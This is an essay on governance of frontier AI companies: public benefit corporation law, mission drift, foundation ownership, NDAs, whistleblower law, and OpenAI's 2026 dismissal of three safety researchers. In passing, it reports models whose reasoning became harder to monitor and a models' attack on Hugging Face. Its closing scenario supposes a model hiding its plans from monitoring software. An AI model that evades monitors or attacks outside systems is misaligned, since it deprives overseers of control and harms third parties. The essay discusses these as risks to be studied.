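Shareholders can also end the duty. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required holders of two-thirds of the voting stock to approve an ordinary company's conversion to a PBC, and leaving the form also required a supermajority. Delaware abolished both requirements in 2020, as Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains. Once the board proposes the change, an ordinary majority can now approve it unless the charter sets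 a higher bar. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon argue that this freedom to leave raises the question of what value the PBC statute provides.

### A lender takes control

In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on what a public benefit corporation's directors owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Its loan agreements required it to have $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had failed to raise the money.

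Two funds that already held about $109 million of MPower's debt offered it $20 million in return for the right to convert the old debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The conversion would increase the funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The chief executive and the company's lawyer recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock asked for one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote.

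Holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing that the committee was uninformed or conflicted. He also held that, unlike directors of ordinary companies, directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to make the best price for shareholders their only aim when they sell control. By this reasoning, an AI company's board could refuse the highest bidder because that bidder planned to close the safety team. The board could also accept that bid and have the same protection, provided it had considered the matter properly.

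Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the decision. The shareholders conceded that the committee was independent, and they had not used their right to request the company's records before suing. Their complaint also concerned the share price rather than the students. Shareholders with documents showing that directors had never discussed the company's mission would have a stronger case.

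The terms of MPower's rescue matter more for AI companies than the ruling. The funds that lent it money got seven board seats and a veto over new shares, further borrowing, and the hiring and firing of managers. MPower remained a public benefit corporation, but its lenders had gained a say in who would carry out its mission.

### What investors pay for

In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) examined 295 companies, including MPower, to see whether investors avoid public benefit corporations (PBCs). They started with Delaware's list of PBCs and found 707 funding rounds between 2013 and 2019, worth more than $2.5 billion. Ten companies received over half of that money. Most of the largest investors were ordinary profit-seeking firms, such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

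PBCs raised less than other startups that had the same kinds of backers, and the gap grew as companies matured.

| Funding stage | Median round, PBCs | Median round, other startups |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $85,000 | $120,000 |
| Seed | $1.6 million | $1.82 million |
| Early venture capital | $4.52 million | $7.05 million |
| Later venture capital | $5 million | $21 million |

The difference in round size remained after Dorff and colleagues controlled for funding stage, industry, year and company age. Investors may have been limiting their risk, but founders who choose the PBC form may also have less ambitious plans for growth. The later-stage comparison includes only 75 PBC rounds. It also leaves out investment firms that never backed a PBC, so it can't show how many investors refused to consider one.

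Companies that sold to consumers raised about $13.7 million each, roughly twice as much as the others. Customers may be willing to pay more for a product with a social purpose. Some companies may instead have been "purpose washing", adopting the legal status for its appeal while running the business purely for profit. Dorff and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

They suggest that investors accept PBC status when good companies are scarce, much as they accept weaker control rights. This explanation fits frontier AI better than the small size of the median round does. Anthropic's public offering alone was worth more than 30 times what all 295 companies raised together. PBC status does not deter investors who badly want to own a company, but this could also be because they expect the status to change little.

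### Missing reports

Most states require benefit corporations to publish reports on their social performance, but Delaware does not. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, looked for these reports from companies formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Of the 100 still active in July 2014, eight had a report, though Murray had expected 30–60% to comply. Excluding another 22 that had no website and didn't answer messages raises the rate only to about 10%.

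Wilburn and Wilburn (2019) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *Benefit Corporations*. They looked for reports on the websites of 1,530 companies and found that most had published none. The excellent reports came from companies that had already focused on social responsibility or had earned private certification as B Corporations, which is separate from the legal status. Good reporting may therefore have depended more on the people running the company than on the law.

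Many of these companies were tiny, and some may barely have been operating. Listed AI companies have lawyers to meet their deadlines, so their reporting rate should be much higher. The studies are more useful as evidence about enforcement, since few states set penalties for failing to report. Researchers also struggle to count benefit corporations. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 from public records, but only about 1,000 of the more than 3,000 in Colorado were in good standing. The report found no comprehensive public list for Delaware.

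### Companies that gave up the status

Elon Musk incorporated xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. Its stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment, and Fan and Nguyen write that concern about AI safety motivated its structure. Nevada law required an outside assessment and a public report every year, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

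MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC, reports that xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status in May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI over OpenAI's mission. The change removed xAI's duties to consider the public and to report on its progress. Nothing in the public record shows that these duties ever affected xAI's decisions, so the later problems with Grok are poor evidence that losing them mattered. The episode is better evidence that a controlling founder can easily abandon a commitment that nobody outside the company can enforce.

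Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was a certified B Corporation when it listed its shares in 2015. The certifying organisation's rules required it to become a public benefit corporation (PBC), which would have needed support from two-thirds of the shares. In 2017, after an activist investor demanded better results, Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut jobs. It let the certification lapse later that year. The two-thirds threshold protected existing PBCs but also discouraged other companies from converting.

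OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2025, but it loosened a commitment in the process by replacing capped profits with ordinary shares. Companies can become PBCs from either a stricter or a looser structure, so PBC status alone is weak evidence of whether their priorities have changed.

### Two ways to define drift

In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019) define mission drift as outsiders' perception that an organisation's actions are inconsistent with what they understand it to be. They note that inconsistent actions can damage trust but may also be necessary when circumstances change. Anthropic's decision to drop its promised pause fits this account. A definition based on perception can explain the damage to the company's reputation, but it doesn't show whether the company or its critics were right.

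*The Governance of Social Enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) focuses on the risk that an organisation will neglect its social purpose as it tries to earn money. It distinguishes organisations that sell to the people they aim to help from those that sell to one group to fund help for another. A lender to the poor, an example of the first kind, can drift by choosing richer customers or charging more. A charity that runs a shop to fund a shelter, an example of the second, can drift by putting its best staff in the shop.

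When safety research also improves an AI company's product, managers may limit it to failures that customers notice. Research on whether a future model could escape control mainly benefits people who aren't customers, so managers can neglect it without losing sales.

### Did commercial money push microlenders away from the poor?

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people banks usually turn away. Many began as charities and later took money from investors, and they are the best-studied example of the pressure that Ebrahim and colleagues describe. Researchers usually look for mission drift in average loan size, because poorer people tend to borrow less.

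Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2007) studied 124 lenders in 49 countries. Lenders to individuals were more profitable than lenders to groups, but they served fewer poor people and women. Among lenders to individuals, the larger ones also tended to make larger loans. This may be drift, or lenders that wanted wealthier customers may have chosen individual lending and grown for that reason.

Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, found no drift in the industry as a whole. Over 11 years, lenders' average loan size did not grow, and they did not shift towards cities or individual borrowers. But loans tended to be larger where the average profit or cost per loan was higher. The industry average could also stay flat if some lenders drifted while others moved closer to the poor.

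The most relevant evidence for AI companies comes from lenders whose costs rose. In 2011, Cull and colleagues studied the effects of government supervision, which is expensive to comply with. Profit-oriented lenders kept their profits steady but served fewer women and fewer customers who were costly to reach, while less commercial lenders accepted lower profits and kept serving these customers. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that managers' willingness to accept lower profits matters most when money is tight.

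Loan size is also a misleading measure, as Armendáriz and Szafarz explained in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2011). A lender may offer larger loans to poor borrowers who have repaid earlier ones, or use profits from richer customers to help more poor people. Suppose a lender has 100 poor borrowers with loans of $200 each. It adds 50 richer borrowers at $1,000 each and uses the profits to lend $200 each to another 40 poor people. The average loan rises from $200 to about $411, although the lender now serves 40% more poor people.

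Loan size can also miss mission drift. When Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a charity, listed its shares in 2007, it still made small loans, mostly to women. But it charged more than 80% interest a year, and its loan sizes didn't show how much borrowers were paying to enrich investors.

A safety team's share of computing power is hard for outsiders to interpret unless they know which experiments the team had to abandon. Microfinance researchers at least had thousands of comparable loans to study, whereas there are only a few frontier AI companies, and they rarely publish their research budgets.

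### Companies that foundations own

Foundations control many Danish companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A foundation has no owners, so the founder's heirs can't sell it or take back its assets. A public authority supervises it and must approve important changes to its charter.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations had more stable ownership, replaced managers less often and borrowed less than other companies. Børsting and Thomsen found that these companies also had better reputations and kept their employees longer, which would help safety researchers who need secure jobs. Advocates of foundation ownership often cite an estimate that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with 10% of others.

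That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so these companies have already passed the age at which many others fail. A takeover may also end an ordinary company's record even though its business continues, while a foundation that must keep its company will refuse to sell. Survival also differs from loyalty to a mission, and many Danish foundations exist partly to keep the company prosperous.

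The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk has used its power for commercial reasons. It owns about 28% of the shares but has about 77% of the votes. In 2025, after the company had lost ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, the foundation pushed for a new chief executive and then replaced much of the board. These changes may have been good management, but the foundation also has reason to care about the share price, because it gets much of its income from the company.

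The charter of Carlsberg's foundation once required it to own a majority of the brewery's capital. In 2007 the foundation loosened this rule to at least 25% of the capital and 51% of the votes, which let Carlsberg issue shares to help pay for a large acquisition. A foundation can therefore let its company raise a lot of money without losing formal control. But Carlsberg was already profitable, while AI companies need far more money before they know whether their next model will pay for itself.

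### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, the companies agreed to create an independent board. The board would protect the social mission and choose most of its own successors, while Unilever would control finance and operations. Unlike a public benefit corporation's employees, this board could sue if Unilever broke the agreement.

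In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. The following year its parent company, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept the products on sale there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the parties settled that December. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements about the war in Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive, David Stever, because of the brand's activism. Unilever denied wrongdoing.

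Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying the independence Unilever had promised was gone. He had sold control 25 years earlier, so his main remaining power was to leave. That December, Unilever separated its ice cream business into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced new rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit on service, that made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other members ineligible. Magnum described this as good governance, but critics saw it as an attack on the board's independence.

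Both could be right, since term limits are common and long-serving members can become complacent. But the owner could use a change in eligibility rules to remove people who were suing it. The arrangement still lasted more than two decades and let the brand take positions that an ordinary subsidiary probably could not. It was weakest when the mission threatened sales or political relations elsewhere in the owner's business, which is also when a safety team would most need such protection.

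### Applying these safeguards to AI companies

The safeguard with the best record is control that nobody can buy or take back. Danish foundations have this kind of control, while Ben & Jerry's board depended on an owner that could change the rules. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are closer to the Danish model because investors cannot simply buy their power to choose directors. That power protects them from shareholders but not from creditors. MPower's lenders won their vetoes when the company needed $20 million within days. An AI company that could not pay for its computing leases might have to accept similar terms, even if no shareholder could outvote its trust.

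An independent source of money would help, but no charity could cover the cost of running a frontier company. An endowment that spends 4% of its value a year would need $25 billion to provide $1 billion annually, a tiny part of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. Paying for safety research alone is more realistic. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away were worth about $112 billion at the offering price. A tenth of that, put into an endowment for safety research, could provide about $450 million a year.

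The endowment would have to be funded by selling shares, because one that keeps Anthropic stock loses value just when the company runs short of money. Researchers would still need the company's permission to study its newest models. The founders have pledged their gifts to charity in general, so they are not obliged to spend them on safety.

Anthropic's stated benefit is too broad for a shareholder to prove that a particular budget cut violates it. A charter with a measurable purpose could require the company to finish specified tests before each release and give safety research a minimum share of computing power. The microfinance studies suggest that relying on one number is risky, because managers could meet the computing target with research that mainly improves products. An outside reviewer could check what the team studied as well as how much computing power it used. Directors might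 refuse to adopt such a rule because it would be harder to keep than a vague one if a rival moved ahead.

Someone must also be able to act when a company breaks its promise. Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation, but those who want faster returns have little reason to defend a safety budget. Superstakeholders, the employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, may not want to defend it either. California's attorney general can enforce OpenAI's agreement without owning shares, much as the Danish authority supervises foundations. But a public official can act only after learning of a breach, and the company's own workers are the people most likely to know about one.

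## Confidentiality agreements, dismissals and whistleblower law

Employees who know that an AI company has broken a safety promise have often signed contracts that limit what they can say about it. The law overrides those contracts mainly when an employee reports lawbreaking to a manager or a government agency, but much of the conduct that worries safety researchers is lawful.

### How silence weakens a safety team

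Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model before the safety team has finished testing it. If others hear about the dispute, colleagues may object, directors may ask questions and talented recruits may join a rival. The executive benefits from overruling the team when

G > pC,

where G is what the executive gains from an early release, C is what the executive loses if others learn of the dispute, and p is the probability that they do. Suppose G is 10 and C is 30. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is 15 and the executive does better to wait. If confidentiality agreements reduce p to 0.2, the expected loss is only 6 and the early release pays. The safety team's evidence is equally strong in both cases.

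People who never hear about the dispute can't act on it either. Directors who know only the chief executive's side will tend to approve the release, as an uninformed boss does in Aghion and Tirole's model. Researchers on another team may have the same worry and keep it to themselves because they think nobody shares it. Dario Amodei hopes that companies will compete for recruits through their safety practices, but recruits can't avoid a company that has dropped a good practice unless somebody tells them about the change.

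Silence from former employees also makes it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one. Suppose a recruit thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious safety problem. Suppose also that, where former employees are free to talk, at least one complains publicly at 60% of companies with such a problem and at 10% of those without. If nobody has complained, the recruit can lower the estimate to 31%. If exit agreements cut both rates by nine-tenths, the absence of complaints lowers the estimate only to 49%. The agreements therefore protect careless companies and leave careful ones with little benefit from having no public critics.

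### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret, even from most of their own staff. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A detailed description of how to defeat those safeguards would help attackers until engineers fix the weakness. Training methods are trade secrets, and if they spread quickly to rivals, they would speed up the AI race that many safety researchers want to slow.

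Secrecy can help safety researchers do their work. Executives who expect to read their remarks in the press may stop putting doubts in writing, or stop inviting the safety team to meetings. A leak can also damage negotiations between companies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes one such case. It was written by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. Someone had told *The Information* about new AI designs whose behaviour would be harder to monitor. The three deny being the source and write that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

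These are good arguments for a non-disclosure agreement that defines what is secret, but much weaker ones for a non-disparagement agreement. A company may want a non-disparagement agreement because it can't always answer a false accusation without revealing something confidential. But it can already sue over false statements of fact that damage its reputation, and a non-disparagement agreement also covers true statements.

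### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a general release giving up legal claims against the company. The release also barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from disclosing that the agreement existed.

Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the part of their stake in OpenAI that they had already earned. One termination letter required a signature within 60 days to keep it. Vox reported that OpenAI gave some people only seven days and resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he said his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

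OpenAI could silence people this way without taking anyone's shares. A former employee with $1 million of vested equity who saw a 10% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $100,000 for posting a criticism. Few people would accept that risk to warn strangers about a former employer, particularly if they weren't sure the warning would change anything.

Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Vox then obtained company documents with such terms and both men's signatures. The signatures don't prove that Altman knew, since executives sign many documents without studying every clause. But the termination letter stated the threat plainly, and it is hard to believe that nobody in management understood what departing staff were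 signing.

OpenAI reversed the policy within days. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return, and dropped those terms from its standard exit papers.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the practice conflicted with the company's mission and that it had begun removing the terms in June. He said anyone who had signed was free to say so, and the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns. This promise was narrower than OpenAI's, because it did not cover people who criticised the company about other things. But severance is usually an extra payment,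 so refusing it costs an employee less than losing equity they have already earned.

### A right to warn

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter asking AI companies for "a right to warn" the public about advanced AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes all 13 as former OpenAI employees, but the list of signatories supports Platformer's count.

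The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

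The last request is the hardest to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. A researcher who had lost a fair argument about a model might sincerely conclude that the company had ignored the danger. The signatories said that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they would give up the right to publish if companies created an adequate anonymous process. So a company could avoid most public disclosures by setting up a channel its employees trusted.

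Platformer complained that the letter gave few details of what had gone wrong. The lack of detail made the warning hard to assess, but it may have been partly due to the confidentiality agreements the signatories objected to.

The following month, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. They alleged that its agreements required employees to give up the rewards the SEC pays to some whistleblowers and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. SEC rules prohibit companies, including unlisted ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations. According to Longterm Wiki, a US senator wrote to Altman in August 2024 to ask for records of changes to the agreements and of employees'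 requests to disclose information.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns now recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. The company says it has had an anonymous telephone and web line for complaints since April 2024. Its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible violations. All four teams answer to the company's executives, which matters mainly for complaints about Altman.

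### When states restricted non-disclosure agreements

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, offers some evidence from other industries on what employees reveal when the law lets them talk. It studies laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as sexual harassment. The paper compares how workers' reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers, changed in those states after the laws with how they changed elsewhere.

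After the laws, workers in the three states reviewed their employers more negatively and were more likely to mention harassment. They also hid less about themselves when they criticised a company. The gap between well-rated and badly rated employers widened, so recruits could learn more from the reviews. The wider gap also supports the idea that silence had made bad employers look more like good ones.

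The comparison's main weakness is that the three states chose to pass these laws, and did so while the #MeToo movement was encouraging people everywhere to report harassment. If the movement had a stronger effect in those states, it could explain some of the change. People who post reviews may also differ from those who don't.

The results carry over to AI companies only in part. A worker can describe harassment without revealing how a product works, and is hard to identify among thousands of anonymous reviewers. A safety researcher's complaint may depend on confidential test results that only five people have seen, so the employer could guess who wrote it. The laws also applied to unlawful conduct, so a hurried but legal release would fall outside them. Still, the study suggests that confidentiality agreements hide real information about employers, and that people come forward when the law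 makes it safer.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni shortly before the *Wall Street Journal* reported it on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He had also studied why it had become harder to monitor the reasoning that the company's Astra models write out before answering. Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and on an effort to get several AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Before joining OpenAI, he was a founding member of Apollo Research, another outside evaluator.

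Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes that all three had posted on X in September in favour of pacing or about safety concerns.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but told him this only verbally and did not identify a message or a date. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no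 longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the executive's messages appeared alongside her own. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

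On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two of OpenAI's internal advisory groups. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders as they had before. They asked OpenAI to let independent evaluators work inside the company, as Altman had promised in September, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

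OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader praised the three and agreed with their recommendations.

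| Question | The three researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What reason did OpenAI give? | Contact with METR (Korbak), contact with outside safety groups (Balesni), an executive's email (Wang) | Repeated violations of policies on sensitive information |
| Was sharing with outside evaluators part of the job? | Yes, for Korbak and Balesni, under the norms of the time | The misconduct went beyond contact with an outside evaluator |
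| Were the rules clear? | No: OpenAI was still developing policies during the investigation | Yes |
| What was the motive? | Punishment for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders | A loss of trust, unrelated to safety concerns |

Both sides agree that OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason, but Balesni called the dismissal "pretextual". OpenAI has not said publicly which information it believes the researchers mishandled or which policy it believes each of them broke, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company did not directly answer when the technology site TechCrunch asked. OpenAI may be protecting confidential material or the privacy of former employees, but nobody outside the company can assess its case without those details.

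The researchers' support for pacing can't by itself explain why OpenAI chose these three. By their own count, 394 of the company's employees had signed a petition in favour of it, and there are no reports of wider dismissals. Contact with outside evaluators is a more plausible explanation for Korbak and Balesni, but it doesn't fit Wang. Either OpenAI investigated three separate complaints at the same time, or a common motive lay behind three different explanations. The public evidence doesn't strongly favour either possibility.

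Some of the dispute would be easy to settle with access to OpenAI's records. An investigator could check whether a written rule existed when Korbak sent his messages to METR and whether his managers had seen similar ones without objecting. Balesni says that directors and senior executives knew about his work with other companies and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They could confirm or deny this. The IT department should have a record of Wang's request. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated product team employees who made similar mistakes.

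By 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of either side's account, and none appears to have followed by early December. None of the three has announced a lawsuit. The Safety and Security Committee received their letter, but its powers concern safety measures and releases, so it could more easily ask questions about the dismissals than reverse them.

OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak in 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account that the alleged leak was a document about safety he had shared with outside researchers. His case also rests largely on his own word, but it shows that the boundary between consulting outsiders and leaking was already unclear, and OpenAI had two years to clarify it before dismissing Korbak.

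The effect on other employees doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. If colleagues can't tell which conversations would get them fired, it is safest to have fewer of them. The only evidence that this has happened comes from the three researchers, who had left by the time they described it. OpenAI could reduce the fear with little downside by publishing the rule the researchers broke, without any secret details.

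### Outside evaluators after the dismissals

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but that work continued. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models or safeguards from inside the company. METR is to look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

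Evaluators have less access than Altman suggested when he promised they would be treated almost like employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

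OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet, and that the company expects to deepen them over time. Starting small is reasonable when outsiders are working with some of OpenAI's most sensitive models. But the rule about unapproved employees removes much of the privacy that a worried researcher would want. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

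Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Mowshowitz quotes more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

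### What whistleblower law protects

Most of OpenAI's American staff are employed at will, which means either side can end the employment at any time without giving a reason. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but only for certain people who report certain kinds of information to certain recipients. A researcher who doesn't meet all three conditions may have no protection.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most relevant of these laws. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced developers. It protects employees, but not contractors, whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. That would include most safety researchers, but might not include an engineer who came across a danger while building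 a product.

Those employees may report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, to a manager, or to a colleague in a similar safety role who has the authority to investigate the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the Act lists, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

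This goes further than ordinary whistleblower law, because it covers reports of catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no other rule. The Act also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. An employee can therefore report a company's failure to follow its framework as a breach of the law. A company could avoid the breach by changing its framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

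Large developers (with annual revenue above $500 million) must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. This gives a safety team a way to reach directors without going through the chief executive. But directors may not see a report for up to three months, and by then the company may have already released the model it concerns.

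If a dismissed employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard would help a researcher whose employer gave vague or changing explanations for the dismissal. A company that had documented an employee's breach of confidentiality could still meet it.

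Older laws fill some of the gaps.

| Law | Who can use it | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in the state | Reports of suspected lawbreaking to government, managers or colleagues who can investigate | Legal but dangerous conduct |
| Dodd-Frank Act and SEC rules | People who report to the SEC, including at private companies | Reports of possible securities violations | Safety problems on which nobody has misled investors |
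| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees and contractors of listed companies | Reports of suspected fraud to managers, federal agencies or Congress | Most companies that have not listed |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most employees who are not supervisors | Acting with colleagues over pay and working conditions | Managers, and most disputes about risks to the public |

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought its employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If the company told investors that it tests every model for a certain danger and then skipped the tests, a researcher who reported this might have a claim under securities law. However, the researcher would need evidence of fraud, and there would be few grounds for a report if the company had promised investors little about safety.

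Federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or evaluators.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to the whole country. As introduced, it covers contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbade the conduct. Workers could not sign these rights away. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

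Company policies can cover conduct that the law does not cover. OpenAI lists intentional violations of its own AI safety policies as misconduct that employees can report, and it forbids retaliation. AIWI, a whistleblower support group, has called this policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier AI company, while disclosing that it had discussed the policy with OpenAI. When AIWI made its comparison, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. A company can change such a policy more easily than it can change a law, and it investigates its own compliance.

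### A risk that breaks no law

Suppose a safety researcher at a large Californian AI company finds that a new model sometimes hides its plans from the software that monitors it. No law forbids releasing such a model, and the company's published framework does not mention such behaviour. The researcher's manager thinks the problem can wait until after the launch. The researcher then describes the finding to an outside evaluator, and the company dismisses the researcher for sharing confidential information.

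The researcher's first defence would be that talking to the evaluator was part of the job. If the company had authorised the conversation and what was said in it, the researcher would not have broken a confidentiality agreement. Korbak and Balesni make roughly this argument. But proving it would not necessarily get the researcher's job back, because an employer that needs no reason to dismiss someone can do so even on a mistaken belief.

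SB 53 doesn't protect the researcher's conversation with a private evaluator, who is neither a public authority nor someone inside the company. This is true even if the researcher is right that the danger is catastrophic. The older California law doesn't protect the conversation either, because the researcher wasn't reporting a suspected violation. The federal bill, as introduced, would leave the same gap, because it would protect only reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company who can deal with the problem.

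The earlier conversation with the manager is more likely to be protected. It could count as a protected report under SB 53 if the researcher reasonably believed the model posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. This may be hard to show for an early warning sign. A model that hides its plans in a test has not hurt anyone, so the researcher would have to explain how the behaviour could lead to a disaster on the scale the Act describes. The best researchers might be the most reluctant to make that claim, because they would know how uncertain it was.

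If the researcher could show this, the company would have to prove that it would have dismissed someone solely for the disclosure to the evaluator. Its case would be strong if it had a clear written rule and had dismissed others for breaking it. The case would be weaker if employees regularly spoke to the evaluator in the same way and only the one who had challenged a launch was dismissed.

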